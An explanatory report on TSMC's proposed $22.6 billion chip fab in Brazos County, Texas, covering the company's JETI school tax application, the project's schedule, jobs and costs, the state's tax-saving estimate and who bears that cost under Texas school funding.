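# TSMC's proposed $22.6 billion chip plant in Texas

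## What TSMC filed in Texas, and what it has not decided

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including the processors that run AI systems. A TSMC subsidiary has applied in Texas for a limit on the school property tax on a proposed $22.6 billion chip plant in Brazos County, near College Station, about 100 miles northwest of Houston. The application became public in November 2026. Production would start in 2031, but TSMC has not decided whether to build the plant. The application lists Arizona, where the company already has a large and growing complex, as the alternative.

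The site lies in College Station's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the ring of land outside a Texas city's limits where the city has some planning powers, according to KXXV's *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026). More importantly, it lies inside the College Station school district, which would give up tax revenue. TSMC's request for a school tax break falls under a 2023 state law, the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI). The Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Applications* page lists the governor, the school district's governing body and the applicant as the parties to a JETI agreement.

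### What TSMC does

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs AI processors and Apple designs phone chips, but neither owns a factory that could make them, so both send their designs to TSMC. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most cutting-edge chips. TSMC, founded in 1987, says it makes chips for more than 500 companies. Because a foundry has no products of its own, it builds each factory based on a guess about what its customers will order several years later. It can move a planned factory to another site until quite late in the process.

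The factory, called a fab, builds circuits in layers on blank silicon wafers, which are discs 300 millimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a kind of stencil called a mask, etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and start again. The whole process, known as front-end manufacturing, takes many hundreds of steps over several months for an advanced wafer, which can hold dozens of large AI processors or hundreds of phone chips.

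Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing technology a process node. Decades ago, the number in a node's name roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches current on and off. Today "2nm" matches no particular dimension, and neighboring gates on a 2-nanometer chip are tens of nanometers apart. A newer node still fits more transistors in the same area, or does the same work with less electricity. TSMC calls its 2-nanometer process N2. The "A" in the names of its successors, A16 and A14, stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so A14 is nominally a 1.4-nanometer process.

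The numbers in process names are not real measurements, but the physical changes between processes are real. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, explains that a transistor has a gate that switches a channel between conducting electricity and not conducting it, which gives the ones and zeros. In N2 and A14, the channel is a stack of thin sheets whose width designers can choose. Wider sheets make a transistor faster but increase its power use. TSMC says A14 will let customers combine transistors of different widths on one chip. The Texas application covers "2-nanometer or more advanced" processes, so it commits the company to that range but leaves the choice of process for later.

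A finished wafer can't be used until another plant cuts it into chips and gives each chip its external connections. For AI processors this stage, called advanced packaging, is itself difficult because one processor contains several pieces of silicon. Logic chips do the calculations, and stacks of memory supply them with data. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the pieces side by side on an interposer, which Deutscher describes as a chip-size network that lets them exchange data.

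Packaging uses different machines from front-end work, and it can arrive years later. TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in volume production since late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). TSMC aims to have CoWoS packaging in Arizona "before 2029", senior vice president Kevin Zhang told Reuters in remarks reproduced in *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. A Texas fab would also produce wafers, which TSMC would have to send to Arizona, Taiwan or somewhere else for packaging unless it also built a packaging plant next door.

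### From a newspaper report to a tax application

The first public sign came from a Taiwanese business paper, the Economic Daily News. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) relayed its story on September 29, 2026. The newspaper's unnamed sources said TSMC was planning a second American manufacturing hub, possibly in Dallas, with as many as six advanced fabs. The cost could exceed the $265 billion TSMC had already pledged to the United States. Reuters published its own story on September 30.

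Texas would be TSMC's "second hub", or "second US complex", only for advanced chips, after Arizona. The company has also run a fab in Camas, Washington, since the 1990s, making chips on much older processes. TSMC makes the same distinction when it calls Phoenix its "first advanced U.S. semiconductor manufacturing site".

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, confirmed the company's interest in Texas at its quarterly earnings conference on October 15. "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation," he said, according to ABC News. He added that the plan was still under deliberation and that most of TSMC's large American customers were asking for more capacity. He also said that TSMC was discussing a role in Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk plans in Texas, and insisted that TSMC must run any plant there. Those talks are separate from the Brazos County application, which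 is for TSMC's own campus.

Chief executive Wei's statement to investors is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak. It shows that TSMC had staff working on Texas at least five weeks before the application surfaced. He did not indicate where in Texas.

TSMC's application is for a site in Brazos County, some 200 miles south of Sherman, the city north of Dallas that was for a while the best guess. On November 3 Wang (2026), in *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman*, reported on Texas development documents that described a $45 billion investment in two fabs by an unidentified manufacturer. The guess was reasonable because Sherman fits the September leak about Dallas, and $45 billion for two fabs comes to $22.5 billion each, almost exactly the figure on TSMC's Brazos County application. But other companies' leading-edge fabs also cost tens of billions, and Sherman is already a chipmaking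 town, with a large Texas Instruments complex. Since the documents don't name TSMC, they are too little evidence to treat Sherman as a TSMC plan or to count the $45 billion in any total of what TSMC might spend in Texas.

On November 23, local outlets reported that TSMC was considering Brazos County, among them the television station KXXV in *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility* (2026). Two days later, 謝 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS, in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*, that the proposal was for a site of more than 3,200 acres, with at least one fab to begin with.

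The application proposes one fab for $22.6 billion, far less than the six fabs and $265 billion reported in September. But the site is much larger than a single fab needs. Deutscher puts TSMC's Phoenix campus, where the company plans about a dozen fabs and packaging plants, at 2,000 acres, and the Texas site is about half again as large. Perhaps the September sources were describing a long-term ambition, and TSMC has filed only for the first part.

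Accounts of the dates conflict. 謝 says TSMC filed on November 23, the day the news broke. But according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026), by November 26 the comptroller (the state's chief tax official) had already recommended that the application go forward, and the state had an estimate of the tax saving. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) did not report the recommendation until December 2.

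TSMC filed its application no later than November 23, and the comptroller appears to have made the recommendation no later than November 26. If GeekRadar, a minor site, was wrong, the recommendation could have come as late as December 2. It is much more likely that TSMC filed before November 23 and that the papers became public that day. Filing on the 23rd would have left the comptroller's staff three days, in Thanksgiving week, to read the application, model the taxes on a $22.6 billion project and reach a recommendation.

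TSMC told the press that the plan was not final and that it had submitted the papers to keep its communication with the local community transparent during the evaluation, 謝 reports. That is an odd reason to apply for a tax limit, since the obvious reason is to lower its taxes. Texas law also requires the comptroller to post every JETI application, along with its map and its statement of economic benefits, whether or not the applicant wants them public.

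TSMC also said in its reply that it was still evaluating, which agrees with what Wei had told investors in October. But TSMC would say the same thing if it had privately decided, because a company gets better terms while a rival site still seems possible, and Brazos County officials were already preparing to consider local tax breaks on top of the state's. The statement is therefore good evidence that TSMC has made no public commitment, but weak evidence of what its managers expect to do.

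TSMC plans to begin production at the Texas plant in 2031 and to make 2-nanometer or more advanced chips there from the start. The headline of Downing (2026), *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, could be misread to mean that the plant would open earlier with older chips and switch to 2nm later. The United States would not have to wait until 2031 for chips of this class. TSMC's December 4 release, as Deutscher reports it, lists both the 2-nanometer process and A14 among those planned for Phoenix.

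The next formal step is a public hearing on the application, which the College Station school district has scheduled for 5 p.m. on December 10, according to KXXV. The district's consent would help settle the tax terms, but TSMC would still have to decide whether to invest.

### The $100 billion announced on December 4

In late November, Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, described Arizona as "on the back burner" for TSMC's further expansion. Six days later, on December 4, Wei joined President Trump in Phoenix at the groundbreaking for the company's fifth Arizona fab and announced an additional $100 billion.

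Nobody has announced that any of this money is for Texas. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports it as an investment in the Arizona campus. Deutscher, who draws on TSMC's release and on reporting by Reuters and CNBC, refers to the company's "U.S. operations", but every project she describes is in Phoenix. The 900-acre South Campus that Trump announced at the ceremony is also there. TSMC says its Arizona campus covers "over 1,100 acres", and adding 900 gives Deutscher's figure of 2,000, so her figure probably includes the new land.

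It is less clear whether the $100 billion is new. In July, the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) announced an extra $100 billion from TSMC for Arizona, which brought the company's American total to $265 billion. If Wei's $100 billion comes on top of that, the total is $365 billion. Deutscher and Stimson both count it this way, as does the White House's December 5 release, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

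TSMC's written statements are either out of date or inconsistent with the new sum. EconoTimes noted on the day of the ceremony that the latest formal statements from the company and the government still listed $265 billion, and that TSMC had published no schedule showing how to count the new sum. AiSeek's *TSMC adds $100 billion to Arizona plans* (2026), an automated news digest, reports that TSMC confirmed after Trump's speech that its planned American investment remains $265 billion, which would mean Wei was restating July's pledge.

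An automated digest is weak evidence for a $100 billion correction, but the number of plants gives it some support. The July investment added four facilities, bringing the total to 12. On December 4 Reuters, as cited by Deutscher, still reported 12 for the Phoenix site, plus a research hub. A second $100 billion should have added something, but no new fab has been listed. Reporters may simply have reused the July count, or the extra money may be meant for more expensive equipment in the same buildings. Until TSMC publishes a larger total, $265 billion is the figure to use for its plans, with $365 billion attributed to the White House.

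| Date (2026) | Event | Bearing on the Texas proposal |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Economic Daily News reports a second hub of up to six fabs | Unnamed sources; Dallas suggested |
| October 15 | Wei confirms that TSMC sent teams to Texas | Company confirms its interest, names no site |
| November 3 | Report of a $45 billion, two-fab project in Sherman | Manufacturer unidentified |
| November 23 | Brazos County application becomes public | First document that ties TSMC to a Texas site |
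| By November 26 | Comptroller recommends the application | State backs the tax limit |
| December 4 | Wei announces $100 billion in Phoenix | Nothing announced for Texas |
| December 10 | School district hearing scheduled | Local step toward a tax agreement |

For Brazos County, the size of TSMC's pledge matters less than the fact that it covers the United States as a whole. A $22.6 billion plant would take up less than 9% of even the lower figure. TSMC could build the plant in Texas and count it toward the pledge, if Washington accepted a Texas plant in place of an Arizona one. It could just as well build the plant on its new land in Phoenix.

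## The application: what the plant would make, cost and employ

TSMC's tax application, number J0055 on the Texas Comptroller's list, is the most detailed public account of the Texas proposal. The applicant is TSMC Arizona Corporation, the subsidiary that runs the Phoenix fabs, so one company is deciding where to put its next factory. *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that Brazos County announced the comptroller's favorable recommendation on November 24, the day after the application became public.

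### Five square miles, one fab to begin with

The site covers about 3,232 acres, or five square miles, south of College Station. It is 1.6 times the size of TSMC's Phoenix campus, according to *德州成晶片新重鎮 台積電馬斯克比鄰* (黃, 2026), a Yam News article that draws on the application and on Tom's Hardware. TSMC plans about a dozen plants in Phoenix. At that density the Texas site would hold nearly twenty, though nobody has proposed that many, and some of the land would go to roads, water treatment and a buffer around the plant.

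In the application, TSMC describes a campus of "one or more" fabs. The county government says this filing covers one fab, according to Newtalk's 黃, so the $22.6 billion is the price of the first building and its contents. The 3,232 acres are the proposed reinvestment zone, the area where the tax agreement could apply. The Texas Comptroller's application form requires a company to map its project inside such a zone, and local officials must designate the zone before anyone signs the agreement. Drawing a large zone costs TSMC little now and leaves room for later fabs. JETI expires at the end of 2033, according to Community Impact's *Aviation semiconductor manufacturers apply for Texas property tax breaks* (2024). Unless the legislature renews it, TSMC would have about two years after the first fab opens to apply for tax limits on others.

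The plant would make logic chips for AI, high-performance computing (the large machines in data centers and laboratories) and mobile devices. These categories cover most of what TSMC sells at the leading edge, so they do not indicate which customers the company has in mind. *台積電擬砸226億美元 德州再建2奈米廠* (羅, 2026) reports that the county also stressed that the project is a factory, not a data center. This matters locally because a data center of the same cost would employ far fewer people.

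TSMC also plans to make its own masks on the site, according to *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026). A mask is a flat plate, about 15 centimeters square, that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip at four times its final size. A machine called a scanner shines light onto the mask, shrinks the image with lenses or mirrors and prints it on the wafer, one small area at a time. A 2-nanometer chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set costs tens of millions of dollars. The scanner prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the masks for those layers are mirrors with a dark pattern on top.

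An electron beam draws each pattern, which can take many hours. Technicians then inspect the mask and repair it, since any flaw will appear in every field the scanner prints. A fab can run without a mask shop, but when a mask gets dirty or a customer corrects a design, the replacement has to be shipped in, often by air. With a shop, TSMC could do this work on campus. The shop would also be easier to justify if several fabs shared it, which is a weak hint that TSMC is considering more fabs after the first.

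### 2,099 jobs

TSMC expects the plant to create 2,099 direct jobs by 2030, the year before production starts. It has to hire early because technicians and engineers need months of training and have to get the machines ready. Newtalk reports an average salary of $133,000, while Yam News reports about $136,000 for 2028. The difference is a little over 2%, about the size of an annual raise, so the two figures may be for different years. Either way, the annual payroll would be around $280 million.

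The number of jobs is consistent with a single fab. NIST, the federal standards agency that administered TSMC's U.S. subsidy award, listed over 6,000 manufacturing jobs for the company's first three Arizona fabs, or about 2,000 each. In Texas, TSMC would invest nearly $11 million per permanent job. Few industries invest so much per worker, so the plant's taxable value matters more to a school district than the number of jobs.

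Reports disagree on the size of the construction workforce. Yam News's 黃 reports about 18,000 workers at the peak in 2029. 中财网's *台积电拟投226亿德州建芯片厂 40年贡献640亿效益* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, gives nearly 10,000 during construction. Both could be right if the lower figure is an average over the construction period, since crews are small at the start and the end. The peak is the relevant figure for planning housing and traffic in College Station.

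中财网 also reports TSMC's estimate that the plant would bring $64 billion in economic benefits over 40 years. JETI applicants must submit such an estimate, and under the Texas Comptroller's *JETI application instructions* the state may reject one it finds unreasonable. The $64 billion comes to $1.6 billion a year, nearly six times the payroll, so most of it must come from assumptions about suppliers, local spending and other indirect effects. The 40-year span is a bigger problem, because TSMC itself is not yet 40 years old, and a fab that opened with 2-nanometer machines would need several new generations of equipment beyond the first set, which the $22.6 billion pays for, to stay useful until 2070.

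TSMC's promised 2,099 jobs are also far more than Texas law requires. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI)* page lists minimums by county population. A project needs 35 jobs and $50 million of investment in a county just below 250,000 people, and 50 jobs and $100 million in one just above. Brazos County's population is close to that threshold. According to Texas Insider's *Texas Fiscal Notes*, the state can no longer waive the jobs requirement, which it often did under the older program, Chapter 313.

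Agreements that companies have already signed suggest that they are held only to the legal minimum number of jobs. The Texas Comptroller's *Current Agreements* list shows 75 required jobs each for a $1.7 billion jet fuel plant and a $429 million aircraft parts factory, and 75 is the minimum for the most populous counties. If the College Station agreement follows the same pattern, TSMC could keep its tax limit with a few dozen employees. It could not run a fab with so few, but the 2,099 jobs would then be a forecast that the district could not enforce.

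### Where the $22.6 billion would go

TSMC budgets about $8.6 billion for buildings and other real property and about $14 billion for machinery and equipment. DIGITIMES's *台積電德州設廠計畫曝光 投資規模估達226億美元* (2026) gives the total as $22.619 billion. Samsung filed a similar application in 2021 for its chip plant in Taylor, about 60 miles west of the TSMC site. Community Impact's *Texas comptroller records show Taylor ISD Chapter 313 agreement* (2021) gives Samsung's budget.

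| | TSMC, Brazos County (2026) | Share | Samsung, Taylor (2021) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and real property | $8.6 billion | 38% | $6 billion | 35% |
| Machinery and equipment | $14 billion | 62% | $11 billion | 65% |
| Total | $22.6 billion | | $17 billion | |

The two splits are close. In both, machinery's share is below the 70 to 80% that people in the industry usually quote for an advanced fab. One likely reason is that the budget for the first fab on an empty site includes roads, power connections and water plants that later fabs will share. TSMC may also be leaving some equipment until after 2031, filling the rest of the building as orders come in.

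WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026), a German report based on the application, gives two figures for the project, $21.7 billion going into it and, in the next sentence, a total investment of $22.6 billion. The $0.9 billion difference could be property that the tax limit would not cover, such as land, which GeekRadar reports TSMC leaves off its list of eligible property. But land is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the 3,232 acres would then cost nearly $280,000 an acre, a very high price for the edge of a Texas college town.

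Downing reports that TSMC has budgeted most of the $14 billion in equipment spending for 2030. That means more than $7 billion, or at least close to a third of the cost of the entire project, would fall in that year. If TSMC also spread the $8.6 billion for buildings evenly over 2027 to 2030, it would spend a little over $2 billion a year on them, bringing its total for 2030 above $9 billion.

The machines would come late partly because a speck of dust far smaller than a bacterium can ruin a chip, so they can't go in until the cleanroom works. TSMC also has a financial reason to wait, because a single extreme ultraviolet scanner costs over $200 million and starts to lose value when it arrives, and a later order gets a newer model. If demand fell in 2029, TSMC could delay its orders or send the scanners to Phoenix or Taiwan, but it could do very little with an empty building in Brazos County.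 A groundbreaking in 2027 would therefore be a smaller commitment than it looks. The equipment orders would be a better sign that TSMC means to produce chips on the planned date. It would have to place many of them a year or more before delivery, so around 2029.

### From bare ground in 2027 to chips in 2031

TSMC gives only a few dates: a start in 2027, the peak of construction in 2029, the bulk of the equipment in 2030 and commercial operation in 2031. The work between those dates follows much the same order at every fab.

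Crews first level the site, lay drains, power lines and water pipes, and pour foundations. The foundations have to be unusually stiff because a scanner must line up each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometers, and vibration from a passing truck can spoil the alignment. Crews then put up the frame, walls and roof of a building several stories high. The production floor sits in the middle, with pumps and chemical lines below it and air-handling equipment above.

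Fitting out the cleanroom is slower and takes more skilled labor. Electricians, pipefitters and welders install systems that continuously replace the air with filtered air and keep temperature and humidity almost constant, along with miles of very clean pipe for gases and purified water. The peak of 18,000 workers in 2029 fits this stage, when these trades work inside while other crews finish the structure and support buildings.

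Then the equipment arrives. One extreme ultraviolet scanner fills about 40 freight containers, and specialists from its Dutch manufacturer, ASML, need months to assemble and adjust it. A fab has hundreds of other machines that coat, etch, clean and measure wafers. Each needs its own connections for power, gas, cooling water and exhaust.

During qualification, engineers run test wafers through the whole line and adjust the machines until the results match those of a fab that already works. They track the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. They also run finished chips hot and at high voltage for weeks to see how the chips age, and customers check that their own designs perform as they should. TSMC begins volume production only after these tests, and output then climbs over a year or more.

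Samsung is now going through these last stages in Taylor. Yam News reports that it held an equipment move-in ceremony in April 2026, aims for trial production of 2-nanometer chips by the end of the year and plans full volume production in 2027. At a similar pace, TSMC could install equipment in Brazos County in 2030 and sell chips in 2031.

TSMC's second Arizona fab has taken longer. In InBusinessPHX's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*, the company says the building was complete in 2025, the year it broke ground on its third fab. Production should start in the second half of 2027, according to HardverFokusz's *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026), about two years after the building was finished. TSMC may have chosen to wait for part of that time, so the gap doesn't prove that the work needs two years. But the Texas plan puts most of the equipment in 2030 and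 sales in 2031, which leaves little slack, so sales seem more likely to start late in 2031 than early. The state's model for the tax estimate also supports a later start, since it has construction continuing into 2031.

### The Arizona alternative

TSMC says in the application that it is choosing a site for a second advanced manufacturing campus in the United States and is also considering buying more land in Arizona. Yam News reports that this land is near the existing complex. It is probably not the 900-acre South Campus that Trump announced on December 4. A November comparison put the Texas site at 1.6 times the size of TSMC's Phoenix site, which is correct only if the Phoenix site already had about 2,000 acres, including South Campus. The alternative to Texas therefore seems to be a further purchase, though TSMC could presumably also build another fab on land it already has.

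Newtalk reports that TSMC acknowledges Arizona's advantages, listing its existing operations, workers, logistics, suppliers and infrastructure. WinFuture adds established training programs to the list. A new fab in Phoenix could borrow experienced engineers from the one next door and share its chemical deliveries. In Brazos County, TSMC would have to build most of this from scratch, although local officials point to Texas A&M University and its engineers.

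TSMC also names the financial tests it applies to each site:

- Return on invested capital is a year's profit as a share of the money tied up in the plant.
- Net present value adds up the project's future cash flows, after shrinking each one for the time TSMC has to wait for it, and subtracts the initial cost. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in five years counts as 62 cents.
- The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which net present value falls to zero.
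- The payback period is the number of years before the plant has earned back its cost.

Property tax worsens all four. A company owes it whether or not the plant makes a profit, and the bill is highest in the early years, when the equipment is new and its taxable value is greatest. Those years also count most in net present value and payback. TSMC argues that without the tax limit Texas would be at a clear competitive disadvantage to Arizona, and WinFuture reports that the company calls approval essential to its decision.

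According to Community Impact, JETI applicants such as TSMC must consider sites in more than one state and show that the tax limit is a compelling factor in their choice. The rule exists because Texas doesn't want to give up revenue from a factory it would have got anyway. By September 2024 the comptroller had declined to recommend one application, which an official in the office said was not "in competition with a site outside the state of Texas".

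Samsung wrote much the same in 2021, under Chapter 313, which shows that such language is standard. Community Impact's *Letter from comptroller shows state support for Samsung semiconductor facility location* (2021) reports that Samsung called the tax limit "a determining factor" and said that without it "the company would likely locate the project in Arizona, New York or Korea". Samsung got the limit and then built in Taylor. This doesn't show that its statement was false, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the limit.

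Arizona is a real alternative, and a stronger one than most applicants can name, because TSMC is already building there. It is much more doubtful that the tax saving would decide where the plant goes. Texas estimates the saving at $354.1 million, about 1.6% of the planned investment, spread over many years. That could tip a close decision, but it could not make up for construction costs that were 5% higher in Texas or a year's delay while suppliers moved in.

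### What the application leaves open

The application gives the district and the governor the information they need to write a tax agreement: the boundaries of the zone, the property that would qualify, and the planned investment for each year. TSMC would be free not to build even after signing an agreement. *An Audit Report on Selected Major Agreements*, from the Texas State Auditor's Office, examined the first two JETI agreements and found that the comptroller's office had processed applications properly and met its deadlines. This gives some assurance that officials follow the rules when they review a project, but it doesn't show whether a company's plans are firm.

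Public reports of the application name no customers and give no monthly wafer capacity. Texas lets applicants separate confidential information from the rest of the filing, under a cover sheet that gives the legal reason, according to Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*. A chipmaker would want to hide its capacity and customer orders from competitors, so TSMC may well have settled both even though the reports omit them.

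The missing capacity figure limits what anyone can conclude from the 2031 date, because a fab can begin with a few thousand wafers a month and add machines for years, or open with most of its equipment in place. The phrase "2-nanometer or more advanced" is also imprecise, since TSMC expects to have newer processes in production by 2031. TSMC could meet every date in the application with either one small production line running a process by then several years old or a full fab running its newest, which would do far more for the supply of AI chips.

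## The state's estimate: what the tax agreement is worth and who pays for it

The Texas Comptroller estimates that a JETI agreement would save TSMC $354.1 million in school operating tax over 20 years. TSMC would pay $405.2 million under the agreement and $759.3 million without it, according to GeekRadar's account of the state's calculation. Both figures assume that TSMC builds the plant, so the agreement costs Texas $354.1 million only if the plant would have come anyway, and Texas gains $405.2 million if TSMC would otherwise have gone to Arizona.

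### How a company gets a JETI agreement

A company sends its application to the comptroller and pays the school district a $30,000 fee. Once the comptroller's staff judge the application complete, they have 60 days to decide whether to recommend it, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Process and Timeline*. Under the Texas Government Code's *Comptroller Action on Application* (2023), the comptroller must recommend an application that passes every test and may not recommend one that fails any of them:

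- The project is of an eligible kind, which includes chip manufacturing.
- Within 20 years of the start of construction, the project is reasonably likely to generate enough state or local tax revenue to offset the school operating tax lost through the agreement.
- The agreement is a compelling factor in a competition between sites, and the company would not invest in Texas without it.
- If the company says the site is in a qualified opportunity zone, a poorer area with special tax treatment, the site really is in one.

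TSMC passes the revenue test because the $405.2 million it would pay is more than the $354.1 million it would save. The test is easy to pass because it ignores what a company would have paid if it had come without a discount. The old Chapter 313 program gave companies even more time to meet it. In a letter on Samsung's Taylor plant, quoted by Community Impact, the comptroller's office counted 25 years from the start of the tax limit.

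After a recommendation, the governor and the school district each have 30 days to decide whether they are willing to make an agreement, and either can stop it. Brazos County announced the recommendation on November 24, so both deadlines should fall around Christmas. The district must also hold a public hearing, with at least 15 days' notice. At its December 10 hearing, the College Station school board will also consider the reinvestment zone, which the Texas Tax Code lets a school district designate within its own territory.

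If both approve, they still have to negotiate the agreement's text with the company, which can take up to a year. Of the 12 applications the comptroller recommended between January 2024 and July 2025, only two had led to signed agreements by the end of that period, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office. The other ten were still under consideration or negotiation. Approval in December would therefore leave TSMC's signing date uncertain.

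TSMC has a reason to sign before it builds. In its *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), a June letter about the Terafab complex in neighboring Grimes County, the Texas Comptroller's office warned that buildings finished before the signing, and equipment already in use by then, could not qualify. The recommendation would also lapse unless the parties signed within a year. If TSMC's letter has the same terms, the company has until about November 2027 to sign. It could start construction before signing, but it would risk losing the discount on whatever it had already built.

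The agreement sets conditions on investment, jobs and wages. The Texas Legislature's *TX HB5* (2023), the bill that created JETI, defines a full-time job as one that provides at least 1,600 hours of work a year, and it does not count construction jobs. Terafab must pay at least $66,668, just over 110% of the average annual wage the state used for comparison. Brazos County's threshold may differ, but TSMC's planned average of about $133,000 should be well above it.

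A company that misses its jobs or wage requirement owes a penalty, and the State Auditor found that both signed agreements include penalty terms and grounds for termination. Each company must also keep what the law calls a viable presence for three years after its discount ends. Under the state's schedule, TSMC would have to do so until the end of 2044.

Each applicant also has to provide a performance bond, a guarantee from an insurer that pays if the company breaks the agreement. The comptroller set Terafab's bonds at a tenth of the estimated saving. At the same rate, TSMC's bond would be about $35 million. The State Auditor found that the governor's office should do more to verify that the bonds are valid. It also found that the office had not documented its conclusion on whether the parent companies could honor their guarantees. The office disputed the criticism of its record-keeping,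 but the auditors stood by it. The risk of default is small for a company as large as TSMC, so these problems matter more for other applicants.

### Why the saving is not simply half

Under JETI, a district taxes none of the new property's value through the tax year in which construction ends, according to the Texas Government Code's *Taxable Value Of Eligible Property*. During the later incentive period, which can last up to ten years, it taxes half the property's market value, or a quarter in an opportunity zone. People often describe JETI as a 50% discount, which leaves out the untaxed construction period.

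Without an agreement, those early years would be expensive. Texas appraises property as of January 1 each year, and a half-finished fab can already be worth billions. In the state's model of Terafab's second phase, taxable value reaches $5.2 billion in the second year of construction and $9.8 billion in the third. Under the agreement, the school district would collect operating tax on only $25 million of that. The $25 million is presumably land, since JETI doesn't cover land and the model taxes this amount in full throughout.

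The state assumes TSMC will build the plant in 2027–31, receive the 50% limit in 2032–41 and be fully taxed after that. Besides the 20-year totals, GeekRadar gives one annual figure, for 2042, when TSMC would owe roughly $35 million with or without the agreement.

If TSMC's tax falls by about 3% a year as equipment ages, as it does at this stage in the Terafab model, the company would pay roughly $165 million in 2042–46. The rest of the $405.2 million, about $240 million, would then be the tax for 2032–41, when TSMC pays half the full tax. The full tax for those ten years would therefore be about $480 million, which leaves about $114 million for the construction years.

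| Years | Share of value taxed | Without the agreement | With the agreement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–31, construction | 0% | about $114 million | about $0 | about $114 million |
| 2032–41, incentive period | 50% | about $480 million | about $240 million | about $240 million |
| 2042–46 | 100% | about $165 million | about $165 million | $0 |
| Comptroller's total | | $759.3 million | $405.2 million | $354.1 million |

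Only the totals come from the state. But the split looks plausible, because construction accounts for 32% of TSMC's saving here, close to the 29% in the published tables for Terafab's second phase.

Overall, TSMC would save 47% of the tax. It would pay no tax for the first five years and full tax for the last five, so the overall saving is close to the 50% it would get in the years between. TSMC would save more during construction if the equipment arrived earlier. Downing reports that TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment for 2030, so most of it would first be appraised in January 2031, a year before the 50% limit begins.

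The plant is worth most during the ten discounted years. Chipmaking equipment loses value fast, so the taxable value of Terafab's second phase falls from $13.5 billion in 2032 to $5.4 billion in 2037. TSMC would start paying in full only after most of that decline. A $35 million bill corresponds to about $5.4 billion of property at the operating tax rate in Anderson-Shiro, one of Terafab's two school districts. That is roughly a quarter of what TSMC plans to spend.

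The actual saving could be quite different from the estimate. Under the Texas Government Code, the chief appraiser of the local appraisal district sets the plant's market value and may not rely on the estimates in the application. If the plant is smaller or built more slowly, TSMC would pay less tax and save less. If it is finished late, it might go untaxed for more years, because the Texas Legislature defines completion as the date when a project can first be used for its purpose. The signed agreement would have to set deadlines to prevent that.

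The saving equals 1.6% of the planned investment, but it is worth less than that to TSMC because it is spread over 15 years. At a discount rate of 10%, with the saving spread evenly within each period, it would be worth just under $200 million in 2027. Property tax is also deductible, so paying less of it would increase TSMC's federal income tax. At the 21% federal rate, TSMC would keep about $155 million in 2027 terms, less than the price of one extreme ultraviolet scanner.

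### Who pays for the discount

The agreement reduces the tax TSMC pays to a school district, but the state bears most of the cost. Texas calculates how much each district should have for operations, mainly from the number and needs of its students. The district pays what it can from its own tax, and the state pays the rest.

Suppose the formula entitles a district to $100 million and local tax raises $70 million, so the state pays $30 million. A new plant that pays $20 million in operating tax cuts the state's payment to $10 million. If an agreement halves the plant's tax, the state pays $20 million. The district has $100 million to spend in all three cases. A district that raises more than its formula amount has to send most of the excess to the state, so the state bears most of the loss there too. Districts bear some of the loss, because they can keep some of the revenue from the last few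 cents of their tax rate.

Officials in the two Terafab districts similarly told residents that the districts lose no money by approving the incentives, because of how Texas funds its schools (Leinfelder, 2026, *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the funding formula supports their claim.

If TSMC would have come anyway, the agreement costs Texas taxpayers an average of about $24 million a year from 2027 to 2041. That is very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars Texas spends on schools each year, and no single district would notice it.

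College Station's school district would probably gain from the plant, with or without the agreement. Its operating budget would stay roughly the same per student, and it would collect school debt tax on the plant's full value. In Anderson-Shiro the debt rate is about 42% of the operating rate. At that ratio, TSMC would pay College Station about $320 million in debt tax over 20 years. The district can spend that money only on repaying bonds, so residents would benefit through new school buildings, a lower debt tax rate or both.

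The main risk for the district is borrowing too much. In the Terafab model, taxable value falls by 60% in the five years after its peak. If College Station issued long-term bonds based on TSMC's first few tax bills, homeowners and other businesses would later cover a growing share of the payments. The district may also need classrooms before it has the money for them. Construction peaks in 2029, and some of the workers will bring children, but most of the taxable equipment arrives in 2030.

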